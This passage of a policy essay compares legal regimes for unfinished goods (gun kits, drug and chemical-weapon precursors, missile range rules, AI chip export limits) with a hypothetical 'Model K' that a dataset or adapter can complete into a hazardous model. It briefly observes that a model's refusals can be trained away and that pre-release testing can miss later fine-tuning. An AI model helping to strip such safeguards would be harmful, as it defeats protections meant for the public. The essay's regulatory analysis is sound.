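The adapter is closest to G-code. A user loads it alongside K's weights, and K scores 70 with no further training. The adapter's numbers mean almost nothing to a human reader. It could still arguably count as speech, because a researcher might publish an adapter so that others can check a result, and the Second Circuit extended coverage even to object code. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the researcher would have to show that this use was communicative. Someone who simply offered a more dangerous K for download would have a much weaker case.

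The paper is an explanation because a reader has to understand it and then do the work. But AI agents can now do much of that work, as the weekend repeat of the Evo 2 experiment showed. If "minimal manipulation" included asking an agent to implement a paper, more and more papers, and eventually textbooks, would become machine-ready without any change to their text. A rule could avoid this by counting only routine conversions, like slicing, in which the file already specifies the result.

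Training scripts are harder to classify. They are source code, and researchers read them to check each other's work. In a 1999 encryption case, the Ninth Circuit cited that kind of use in holding that source code was expressive, though it later withdrew the opinion. But a script also runs on a single command. By itself it may contribute very little, because the script that trains K on hazardous material could equally well train it on poetry. With both the script and the dataset, a user can complete K without making any further decisions. The pair therefore resembles a machine-ready file even if neither part does alone. ATF had the same problem with the blank and the jig.

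The dataset is the hardest item to classify under this distinction. If it consists of scientific papers, people can read them, and the export rule already lists datasets among the things researchers may publish. But nobody reads hundreds of millions of words from start to finish, and if the publisher has arranged the text as training examples, its main use is to train a model. A court following the Third Circuit would probably ask who had downloaded it and why.

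Using readiness as the test has a more basic problem. A G-code file contains nearly all the design work that went into the gun part. For an unfinished model, most of the work may be in the data, since a competent programmer or an agent can write a training script with little effort. A rule limited to machine-ready files would cover the adapter but might let a developer freely publish the dataset without the script.

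A rule like Commerce's would also apply to whoever posts the file, whether or not they made the model. If it covered datasets, it would apply to the stranger in K's late variant, whom a rule about kits would not cover. But it would require permission to publish, which invites the kind of First Amendment challenge that New Jersey is still fighting. Requiring K's developer to test the model with whatever data it releases would probably raise less of a free speech problem, because the developer could still publish the data without a licence.

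## Precursor chemicals for drugs and chemical weapons

A precursor is a chemical that someone can use to make a controlled drug or a toxic agent. An unfinished pistol frame is obviously meant to become a gun, but a precursor may look nothing like the final product and may have ordinary uses in medicines, plastics or perfume. In these respects, a precursor resembles a training dataset more than a gun kit does.

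Drug laws control precursors mainly by listing them, and anyone who trades in a listed chemical has certain duties, whatever they plan to do with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies chemicals mainly by their intended use, so even a common industrial chemical counts as a chemical weapon if a government holds it to make one.

### How a drug precursor gets onto a list

The main treaty on drug precursors is the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking. Article 12 requires member countries to take the measures they consider appropriate to keep listed chemicals away from illegal drug makers. Table I of the treaty mostly contains substances that become part of the drug itself, and Table II mostly contains solvents, acids and other bulk chemicals used to make it. The controls on Table I chemicals are stricter because a country can require advance notice of every shipment sent to it.

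Any member country can propose an addition to the list of controlled precursors, and so can the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors the drug treaties. Governments comment, the INCB assesses the chemical, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, decides by a two-thirds majority. The decision takes effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments.

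In March 2024, the Commission added two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants to the list of controlled chemicals, but the controls did not apply until December (INCB, 2025). About three months later, in March 2025, authorities used the system of advance notices to stop 3 tons of one newly listed fentanyl precursor, according to an INCB press release published by United Nations in Ukraine. UN News (2026) reported that more than 190 countries and territories took part in this system in 2025 and monitored over 34,000 planned shipments of listed precursors. The great advantage of a list is that a customs officer only has to know the name of the chemical and who is sending it to whom.

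The United States has its own two lists. List I covers chemicals important for making a controlled drug, and List II covers other chemicals that drug makers use, such as solvents. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add a chemical after publishing a proposal and taking comments. Companies that distribute, import or export List I chemicals must register with the DEA, and sellers of chemicals on either list must keep records of larger transactions and report suspicious ones.

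Quantity limits spare small users from this paperwork. Acetone, the solvent in many nail-polish removers, is on List II, but a domestic sale counts only from 50 gallons. The rules add up a customer's purchases within a calendar month to stop buyers from avoiding the limit by splitting orders. Three orders of 20 gallons in the same month count as 60, and the seller has to record them. Some List I chemicals, including several used to make fentanyl, have no lower limit. Pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine, has limits on how much shoppers can buy. A pharmacy may sell one customer at most 3.6 grams a day, and the customer may buy at most 9 grams in 30 days.

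American law also has a purpose test, but it applies only to listed chemicals. It is a crime to possess or distribute one while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make a controlled drug.

The European Union currently sorts precursors into four categories with different duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025) would replace them with three. It would also exempt a mixture containing a listed chemical if nobody could easily use or extract the chemical by "readily applicable or economically viable means", or if the chemical's concentration was below a set limit. The first exemption requires a judgement about how much work remains, like ATF's "readily" standard for gun kits, while a laboratory can check the second by measuring the concentration.

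### Chemicals designed to fall outside the list

A chemist can change a listed precursor slightly so that it is legally a different substance. The drug maker then reverses the change after delivery or uses the new substance in place of the old one. Officials call these chemicals designer precursors. The added atoms serve much the same purpose as the plastic tabs that Polymer80 left on its pistol frames.

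The European Commission defines designer precursors as close relatives of controlled precursors that have no known legitimate use, apart from research and innovation. Its 2020 evaluation of the current EU rules found that listing one substance at a time was too slow. Whenever the EU listed a new chemical, criminals could "tweak some molecules" to produce another, often in less time than the listing took. A list of hazardous training data would have a similar weakness, since anyone can reword a text.

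Another problem is that precursor lists were a response to diversion, in which a chemical leaves the legal market for the illegal one. The controls therefore depend on honest companies that hold licences, check their customers and report suspicious orders. Designer precursors rarely enter legitimate supply chains, so there may be no honest company to notice them. But this also makes them easier to ban than a solvent that whole industries rely on, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory has a legitimate use for them.

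In a little over a decade, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs has added 28 precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants and fentanyl-type drugs to the 1988 tables, according to remarks by Justice Tettey of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) recorded by CND Blog. At least 21 of them were designer precursors, judging by a 2025 INCB presentation. Most of these additions were therefore a response to chemicals that had little use except to avoid the existing controls.

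Tettey also reported that the number of known new psychoactive substances, which are drugs rather than ingredients, rose from 254 in 2013 to over 1,400, and that the Commission placed 89 of them, about 6 percent, under control. These figures exaggerate the gap between new drugs and controls, because the Commission chose the most harmful and persistent substances and many of the others may never have sold well.

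The EU can add chemicals on its own, and in 2026 it placed nine more precursors under control, eight of them linked to synthetic stimulants called cathinones. The EU Drugs Agency (EUDA) assessed the chemicals in 2025, the legislation came out in April 2026, and the controls applied from September 18 (EUDA, 2026). This is fairly quick for legislation, but it still gave producers several months' public notice of exactly which molecules to stop selling.

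### Listing whole families

Regulators can list a chemical's relatives before anyone sells them. The 16 stimulant precursors that the UN listed in 2024 came from two families of related chemicals, nine from one and seven from the other. The European Commission describes this as the start of proactive scheduling at the UN. But the UN still named each substance, so a relative outside the 16 would need another decision. A limited search found no precursors added since then. UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026), which announced the decisions of March 2026, covers three new drugs and no precursors.

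A broader method defines a family of chemicals by structure. The law describes a base molecule and a set of changes to it, and covers any substance that fits the description, even if nobody has made it yet. According to the European Commission, the United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and, recently, China have extended their controls to families or derivatives of listed precursors.

The size of a family grows very quickly with the number of places where the base molecule can vary. If it can vary in two places, and each can hold any of ten groups of atoms, the definition covers 100 substances. With four such places, it covers 10,000. Those 10,000 may include a useful medicine or dye, and every chemical company has to check its catalogue against all of them.

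The European Commission considered a narrow and a broad version and chose the narrow one, which covers a limited number of precise modifications to each base molecule. The broad version would have covered more substances, but it was expected to achieve largely the same results at a higher cost, and some member states doubted that they could enforce it. The narrow version would still raise enforcement costs by about 10 percent, and companies would pay about €7.7 million in one-time costs to make sure they weren't selling anything newly banned. The Commission expects savings from digital paperwork to outweigh these costs.

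Companies told the Commission that they wanted a clear identifier for each banned substance, ideally a registry number that software could match. A family definition can't fully provide this, because substances that don't exist yet have no registry numbers. The EU Drugs Agency would instead maintain a database with a tool to help companies work out whether a chemical is covered. The fair-notice problem is milder here than with gun kits. A company may need a chemist to find the answer, but two competent chemists should agree on it more reliably than two judges applying the word "readily".

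The proposal would ban trading, possessing or using designer precursors, except for legitimate work. A researcher who needs a small quantity would only have to notify the authorities beforehand. Anyone who needs more, or has another legitimate use, would need a licence. If a member of a banned family turns out to have an ordinary use, the EU could exempt that substance alone.

The proposal also has a purpose test, under which authorities could seize a chemical that no list or family covers if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was intended for illegal drugs. The Commission thus did not think that even much better lists would be enough. Bąkowski (2026), in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, likewise attributes the current system's difficulties to its reliance on individual substances in a changing drug market.

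Two committees of the European Parliament backed the plan by 85 votes to four in a result announced on November 4, 2026. They kept the ban on designer precursors and added proposals, according to the Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026), that companies report suspicious transactions in unlisted precursors too and that member states be able to restrict a dangerous new substance temporarily while the Commission spent up to three months considering an EU-wide measure. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states have since agreed on stricter rules that include the ban, according to the Albanian news site 24 Orë's *BE-ja shtrëngon kontrollet mbi kimikatet që prodhojnë drogë* (2026). Under the Commission's original text, most of the new rules would not apply for another three years.

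### What happened when ingredients ran short

Controlling precursors is worthwhile only if losing an ingredient hinders drug makers. The best-known evidence comes from the United States, where the government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors in mid-1995. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects.

| Measure | Change after the disruption |
|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled |
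| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 percent |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50 percent |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35 percent |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Fell 55 percent |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 percent |

These effects are huge by the standards of drug policy, and several independent measures changed together, which makes coincidence unlikely. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, and the improvements in health and arrests were temporary. They conclude, in a passage Shostack quotes at length in *It's hard to change a market*, that the intervention was possibly the DEA's greatest success against the supply of a major drug. They attribute this success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and doubt that the approach would work as well for cocaine or heroin,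 whose sources are less centralised.

The study examines a sudden loss of supply, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a government only adds a chemical to a control list. A gradual restriction gives drug makers time to adjust. The study suggests that controlling ingredients works best when there are few suppliers and substitutes are hard to find, and that even then the effect may be temporary.

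Later American rules restricted sales of cold medicines, and states adopted them at different times. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states with and without the rules, and estimated that the rules reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. This benefits people who live nearby, because the laboratories are dangerous, but having fewer local laboratories does not necessarily mean there is less methamphetamine if users can buy it from somewhere else.

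Precursor rules may have strengthened larger criminal groups in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the methamphetamine market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that the rules were not necessarily effective in suppressing the market or improving public health, and that organised crime and foreign groups became more involved. Small producers who lose access to pharmacy medicines have to stop or find a supplier, and the suppliers still in business tend to be larger criminal groups.

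The newest evidence concerns fentanyl. US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold over 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023, then fell sharply. By the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by over a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) suggest that a major disruption of the illegal trade explains much of the decline. Because the trade has no published sales figures, they combined US and Canadian government data with discussions on Reddit.

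An American policy can't easily explain a fall in Canadian deaths. The team dates the start of the fall to mid- or late 2023 and says it continued in both countries in 2024. Because the two countries have different health systems and drug laws, they are more likely to have shared a supplier than to have fixed the same problem separately in the same year.

The team is more cautious about what caused the disruption, describing it as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions" in a passage quoted in Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026). The Axios headline omits "possibly". The University of Maryland's own account, *Global fentanyl supply disruption led to drop in opioid overdose deaths* (Driscoll, 2026), is also firmer than the paper, presenting a change in the availability of precursors as the likely reason that lives were saved.

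The evidence that fentanyl became scarcer is stronger than the evidence that controls on precursors caused the scarcity. Fighting among traffickers, for example, could have caused it instead.

Critics also question the first claim, or at least how much of the fall it explains. A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the paper excellent and accepts that a temporary supply shock may have contributed. But he doubts single-cause explanations, and also credits safer patterns of drug use and wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. These explanations can all be partly true. Purity data could help separate them, because naloxone saves people without making the drug weaker.

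Jonathan Caulkins, one of the paper's authors, had been sceptical about seizing finished drugs, telling the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that traffickers who lose a shipment "can usually just replace it". An ingredient with few suppliers is harder to replace, at least for a while. The methamphetamine and fentanyl cases make it plausible that controls on ingredients can save many lives, but they don't show that a longer list of controlled ingredients would have the same effect.

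### Weapons kept in two parts

Some chemical weapons are also stored unfinished. A binary munition holds two chemicals in separate containers, and they mix and react to form the toxic agent only when someone fires the weapon, or shortly before. Each chemical is much less dangerous than the agent, so soldiers can store and move them more safely. The United States produced artillery shells of this type in the late 1980s and stored the two parts separately.

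An inspector who tested either container for nerve agent would find none. Each half would pass the equivalent of an as-shipped test for AI models, but an army with both halves effectively has a chemical weapon.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention knew about these weapons and wrote the treaty to cover them. It entered into force in 1997, and nearly every country has joined. The treaty covers these weapons mainly through three definitions.

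- A precursor is any chemical reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, by whatever method.
- A key component is the precursor in a binary weapon that does most to determine how toxic the final product is, and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals in the weapon.
- Chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for purposes the treaty allows, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

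The treaty lists the permitted purposes for using chemicals, which include industry, agriculture, medicine, research, law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons and some other military uses, and it forbids all others. A government can't escape the ban by inventing a new chemical, because the definition doesn't depend on which chemical it is.

Because of the words about types and quantities, the purpose test doesn't depend only on what a government says about itself. If a defence laboratory says it holds a nerve agent to test gas masks, a few hundred grams would be consistent with that purpose, but five tonnes would not, even if the laboratory's director sincerely intended only to test masks.

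The definition also applies to chemicals, munitions and specialised equipment "together or separately", so a precursor held for a weapon is already a chemical weapon, even if the government has no shells to put it in. Splitting up the parts does not take them outside the definition, whereas American gun regulators had to deal with sellers who shipped a blank and its jig in different boxes.

### What the schedules are for

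The Convention also has lists, called schedules, which determine what factories and laboratories must declare and where inspectors go. The schedules don't define what is forbidden.

| Schedule | Chemicals | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents and their closest precursors, with little or no other use | 100 grams, for most research laboratories |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large quantities | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
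| 3 | Chemicals that could serve as weapons or precursors but that industry makes in large quantities | 30 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, across all permitted purposes. Factories that make Schedule 3 chemicals become subject to routine inspections at 200 tonnes a year. The limits are lowest for chemicals with the least legitimate use, so a small amount of a warfare agent gets more scrutiny than a much larger amount of an industrial chemical.

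These lists can fall behind just as drug lists do. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the schedules. The member states added such agents only in November 2019. The weapon was already illegal, because the general definition of a chemical weapon covers an agent made for an assassination, but the delay affected declarations and inspections. By contrast, a designer precursor for drugs may be legal to sell until it is listed.

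### Syria's industrial alcohol

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. The stock included about 120 tonnes of a common industrial alcohol used as a solvent and disinfectant. Syria had kept it as one component of a binary nerve agent.

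The alcohol was covered because it was a reactant and Syria intended it for a weapon. A rule limited to listed chemicals or key components would have missed it, since it is on none of the three schedules and the other chemical did more to determine how toxic the product was. Once Syria declared the alcohol, it had to destroy it, and did so at home under OPCW verification in 2014. Ships took the more dangerous chemicals abroad for destruction.

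The quantity alone would not have shown that the alcohol was meant for weapons, since 120 tonnes would be an ordinary order for a maker of paint or cleaning products. Syria could legally have held the same alcohol for use in hospitals.

Syria's case therefore illustrates well what the definition covers, but it is a poor test of whether anyone could enforce the definition against an unwilling government. Syria said what the alcohol was for, under threat of American air strikes, so nobody had to prove it. Syria gave inspectors much less help with what it had left out, and the OPCW reported for years that it could not consider the country's declaration accurate and complete.

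Chlorine was even harder to control, because it is not listed in any schedule and cities need it to make water safe to drink. After Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons, international investigators attributed several chlorine attacks to government forces. A chlorine cylinder at a waterworks is lawful, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone decides to use it as one, for example by dropping it from a helicopter. Inspectors can count cylinders, but good evidence of that decision usually emerges only after an attack.

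Any member of the Convention with such doubts can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of a site in another member state, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may fear revealing how they got their information, being wrong in public, or inviting an inspection in return. A purpose-based rule therefore needs someone who is willing to make an accusation as well as able to inspect.

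### When a purpose-based rule covers too much

A definition broad enough to cover alcohol and chlorine can also cover cases that nobody intended. The United States copied the Convention's definition into its criminal law, and prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the car, door and mailbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The law, read literally, applied to Bond because she had toxic chemicals and her purpose was not peaceful.

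In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The majority thought Congress would have been clearer if it had wanted to treat local assaults as chemical weapons cases, and pointed out that on the government's reading even the detergent under a kitchen sink could be a chemical weapon. The outcome seems sensible, but the Court reached it by reading into the law a limit that its definition doesn't contain. A regulator drafting a purpose-based rule would do better to state the limit in the rule, such as a minimum scale of harm.

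The Convention's combination of a purpose test and lists still seems better than either method alone. The purpose test determines what is forbidden, so nobody can get around the ban by using a new chemical. Honest companies use the lists to see what they must report, and inspectors use them to decide where to start. The European Commission's proposal for drugs would also combine the two methods, by adding a purpose test to what is mainly a system of lists.

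Model K raises a difficulty that neither chemical regime faces. Its weights resemble Syria's alcohol because they have many ordinary uses and become dangerous only when combined with something else, while its dataset is closer to the key component. But the test of types and quantities would help very little, because a researcher who wants to study the dataset and an attacker who wants to complete K both need exactly one copy, so neither has to order a suspicious amount.

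## Export controls on kits, unfinished goods and chips below the limit

Under export controls, a company needs a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Officials who write these controls and customs rules have had to deal with weapons shipped as rough castings, machines shipped as boxes of parts, and computers shipped as separate boards. They have variously defined unfinished goods by their shape, their parts, or the most they could do. Since 2022 the United States has also set numerical limits on AI chips, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them.

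### Goods that arrive in pieces

Most countries classify imports using the Harmonized System, a shared list of goods that helps determine the duty on each import. If bicycles carried a higher duty than bicycle parts, importers would have a reason to ship bicycles in pieces. General Rule 2(a) of the system removes most of that advantage. The Australian Border Force's *General rules for the interpretation of Schedule 3* reproduces the rule. An entry for an article also covers an unfinished one that has "the essential character of the complete or finished article", and a complete one that arrives unassembled.

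Under the official notes to the system, for example, a bicycle without its saddle and tyres still counts as a bicycle. The notes also cover blanks, which have roughly the shape of the finished article and almost no use except to be made into it. The small plastic tubes that factories blow into bottles are blanks. A plain metal bar is not, because it could be made into many things.

Under the notes, customs officers ignore how complicated a kit is to assemble, provided that the parts only need putting together. A machine that takes engineers a week to assemble therefore counts as finished. ATF, by contrast, would weigh the time and expertise needed to assemble a gun kit. American customs law applies the same idea as the notes to rules on where goods come from. For some products, a change of tariff category doesn't count if it results only from assembling parts that Rule 2(a) already treats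 as the finished good.

The rule applies to goods "as presented", meaning in the state in which they reach the border. An importer who brings in the frames in May and the wheels in June might therefore avoid it, unless national law treats the two shipments as one. Model K and its dataset, published on the same day, would resemble a single shipment, but they would not if the dataset had been published a month later.

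"Essential character" is also hard to apply to an AI model. Pretraining accounts for nearly all of Model K's cost and most of what it can do, so K arguably has the essential character of the finished model even without the dataset. But this is true of every base model, and a testing rule that treated them all as finished would give regulators no way to identify the ones worth completing.

### Castings that already look like weapons

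American arms-export law covers forgings, castings and other unfinished products once they are clearly identifiable as defence articles by their "mechanical properties, material composition, geometry, or function" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Defense article*). The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has the same wording under an earlier section number, so the wording has lasted more than a decade.

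A factory that makes howitzer breeches starts with a steel bar, which is not a defence article. Once the factory has forged the bar into the rough shape of a breech, an expert can tell what it will be, and the factory needs a licence to export it even if months of machining remain. The test does not depend on how easy the remaining work is. ATF used similar words in its 2022 gun rule to exclude unformed blocks of metal, but combined them with the "readily" standard.

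ATF's rule on importing unfinished arms, *Forgings, castings, and machined bodies*, exempts items "in normal commercial use", so it doesn't cover a casting that factories also use for tractors.

Controlling unfinished goods by their recognisable shape works for metal because each step of shaping rules out other uses; a forged gun breech, for example, can't easily be made into a plough. Training an AI model usually adds uses without removing the old ones, and nobody can tell from the weights what the model will become. The dataset published with a model is probably the closest equivalent to a recognisable shape.

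### Special parts and ordinary bolts

A list of controlled weapons has to address their parts, but covering every part would mean regulating even the screws. American export law uses the term "specially designed" to determine which parts are controlled, and defines it in two steps.

The first step in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specially designed* is broad. An item qualifies if development has given it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled performance. A part, component, accessory or attachment also qualifies if it is for use in or with a defense article, which would cover any screw in a fighter jet.

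The second step releases ordinary items. It exempts fasteners, washers and spacers "regardless of form or fit", including a bolt sized to fit only one fighter. The definition also releases some parts equivalent to ones already in production for uncontrolled goods. A wing spar made only for the fighter would normally stay covered.

The Commerce Department's similar definition for the goods it controls took effect in October 2013, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). Exporters can apply the broad test and the exclusions in either order. In an example from the bureau, a company classifying a fastener can start with the exclusions and skip the broad test if the fastener qualifies for one. Regulations current in August 2026 still refer to the conditions in the broad test as the "catch" paragraphs.

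Other governments use the term "specially designed" more narrowly. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary group of 35 countries that coordinate their controls on missiles and missile technology. Under its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. Other entries in the annex use two looser terms. Equipment "designed or modified" for missiles can have other uses, as with a titanium-coated pump that could also handle corrosive fluids. Equipment "usable in" a missile needn't have been adapted for one. The annex's example is any memory circuit built to military specifications.

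These terms would have very different results for Model K's dataset. If researchers could also use it to train a filter that detects hazardous text, it would not be "specially designed" in the missile regime's sense. It would still be "designed or modified" for completing K if the developer had arranged it as training examples for that purpose. "Usable in" would cover the dataset and also any textbook on the subject. The American approach seems the most practical, because a regulator could control materials made for completing a model and exempt ordinary items such as standard training scripts. But someone would have to decide which datasets count as ordinary items.

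### Judging a missile by its maximum range

The missile regime applies its strictest controls to rockets and drones that can deliver at least 500 kg to a distance of at least 300 km. Members have agreed to a strong presumption against exporting them. A manufacturer could try to avoid these controls by adding software that stops the engine early, or by advertising the missile with an unusually heavy payload that shortens its range.

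The annex bases range on "the maximum capability based on the design characteristics of the system", assuming full fuel tanks and the most favourable trajectory. Officials ignore outside factors such as "operational restrictions" and the limits of data links. When they review an export, they must also consider the system's ability to trade range for payload. These rules were still current in late 2025, when the European Union updated its export list and cited the March 2024 annex in its *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

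An invented missile shows how the trade works. Suppose that each kilogram removed from its payload adds half a kilometre of range. The seller has two brochures:

- One offers 250 km with a 700 kg payload, which is below the range limit.
- The other offers 400 km with a 400 kg payload, which is below the payload limit.

Taking 200 kg off the payload in the first brochure increases the range by 100 km, and adding 100 kg to the payload in the second reduces it by 50 km. Either way, the missile can carry 500 kg for 350 km. It exceeds both limits, although neither brochure shows this.

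The rate used here for trading payload against range comes from a 2012 agreement in which the United States accepted South Korean ballistic missiles with a range of 800 km and a 500 kg payload, or 550 km and 1,000 kg, according to Arms Control Wonk's *RoK Missile Rationale Roulette* (2012). These limits were negotiated, so they give only a rough idea of how a particular missile would perform, and a real missile's range doesn't change linearly with payload. According to the same article, cutting the payload to 400 kg would probably put Beijing and Tokyo in range. The agreement concerned South Korea's own arsenal. Davenport's *South Korea Extends Missile Range* explains that the export control regime itself doesn't stop members from building longer-range missiles for themselves.

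The US government's handbook to the annex, MTCR (2017), warns that a missile's inherent capability can differ greatly from the manufacturer's specifications. A space rocket sold for launching satellites under 500 kg might carry a heavier load more than 300 km. The handbook also mentions trading range for payload by changing the amount of propellant or making "other modifications", which raises the question of how much modification to count.

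According to the US Department of Defense, the Soviet Scud B missile carried a warhead of about 1,000 kg for 300 km, while the Al Hussein, Iraq's modified version from the 1980s, carried at most half that weight for about 600 km. The lighter warhead explained only part of the extra range. Iraq also used sections cut from other Scuds to enlarge the fuel and oxidiser tanks, which then held about a quarter more. The modified missile was less accurate and often broke apart in flight. A strict calculation of the original's maximum range, with its own tanks full, would have missed some of the gain, much as a test of Model K with only its published dataset would miss the effect of better data that somebody else adds.

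The rule also depends on governments applying it to their own exports. India and Russia limited the range of their jointly built BrahMos cruise missile to 290 km because Russia belonged to the regime and India did not. After India joined in 2016, The Hindu's *Range of BrahMos to be doubled* quoted sources saying that going beyond 600 km would need only "slight re-engineering". The Morung Express' *India to increase range of BrahMos missile to 450 km* reported that the missile could already exceed 290 km and needed a software change for a test at 450 km.

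If these reports are right, the missile's design maximum was probably above 300 km while Russia was sharing it as a 290 km missile. Its warhead weighed only 200 to 300 kg, according to Janes (2022), so it would fall under the regime's looser controls on missiles with a range of 300 km, rather than its strictest category. The stated range is still suspiciously close to 300 km. Members decide for themselves whether to approve an export, and no outside body checks their calculations.

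This rule is the closest of the older ones to a completed-model test. A refusal that anyone can train away is much like an operational restriction, and so is a licence that forbids harmful use. Under the rule, Model K's score would be 70 instead of 35. Engineers can estimate a missile's maximum from its fuel, mass and engine, but nobody can calculate a model's maximum from its weights. A tester would have to train the model, and the result would depend on the data and the budget.

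### Computers that buyers can join together

Limits on computer performance had a similar gap, because a buyer could order several machines below the limit and combine them. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries agree on common lists of arms and civilian goods with military uses. Its entry for computers covers complete computers above a stated performance and also electronic assemblies specially designed or modified to exceed that limit when combined. A note in the American version restricts the second part to assemblies that are below the limit when shipped separately.

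The American limit has been 70 weighted teraflops since March 2023. A weighted teraflop is a trillion calculations per second, adjusted for the type of processor. If a company designs boards rated at 40 to work together in pairs, it needs a licence to export even one, because two reach 80. A different note exempts assemblies made for a product family whose largest version stays under the limit. The limit therefore applies to the largest system the boards were designed to form, regardless of how many the customer buys.

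The entry doesn't cover ordinary office computers that a buyer connects over a network, because nobody designed them for that purpose. But it handles parts shipped in separate boxes more simply than the gun rule does, since officials can examine the design of one board without proving that two sellers coordinated.

Limits on performance also need regular updating. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older measure of computer speed, which was counted in millions of theoretical operations per second. An early limit under the new formula was 0.75 weighted teraflops, less than a ninetieth of the present one.

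The countries last raised the limit, from 29 to 70, because ordinary commercial servers were about to exceed it. Banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories wanted these servers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The countries chose 70 to allow for a few years' growth. They agreed on it in December 2021, but the American increase took effect 15 months later, partly because the law requires a report to Congress 60 days before any such adjustment. The same rule removed controls on four manufacturing processes that had been on the list since 1996 and had later become common in making cars and golf clubs.

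### Chips designed to fall below the 2022 limits

Numerical limits are harder to keep effective for AI chips, because makers could redesign the chips within months to fall below them. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast it could exchange data with other chips.

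The rule measured computing speed by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 because it could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second limit.

Nvidia only had to get its chips below one limit. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed in March 2023 with the same reduction. Nvidia said customers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit. The chip would therefore have met a rule based on the maximum performance it was designed to reach, at least for data exchange.

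The slower connection was a handicap because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, but engineers could partly work around it. The H800 scored about 15,800 for computing speed, more than three times the limit for that measure, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The limit on data exchange was clear and Nvidia complied with it, but Chinese companies still had very capable chips.

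The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule in October 2023. It removed the limit on data exchange, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. This covered the A800 and H800. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density limit, a company could have sold many small chips, each well below 4,800, for the buyer to combine.

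Suppose a data-centre chip scores 2,000. It needs a licence if it uses 400 square millimetres of silicon, which gives it a density of 5.0, but not if it uses 800 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.5. A designer can therefore get below the limit by using a larger piece of silicon, but that makes each chip more expensive.

Nvidia designed two more products to fit the new limits.

| Chip | Introduced | Relevant limit | Chip's value |
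|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | 600 gigabytes per second | 400 |
| H800 | March 2023 | 600 gigabytes per second | 400 |
| RTX 4090 D, a gaming card | December 2023 | Score of 4,800 | 4,707 |
| H20 | Early 2024 | Score of 2,400, for chips of its density | 2,368 |

The revision had some effect, since the H20 was much slower at computing than the H800. But the H20 had fast memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users. As with the H800, officials found that a chip below the limit was more useful than they wanted, and in April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. In July it said it would grant some licences.

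### Unfinished chips that a foundry can't identify

A foundry makes dies, the small pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, to other companies' designs. A packaging firm then joins one or more dies with memory and connections to make a working chip. The foundry may not know what the finished product will be, and a dishonest customer has an incentive to mislead it.

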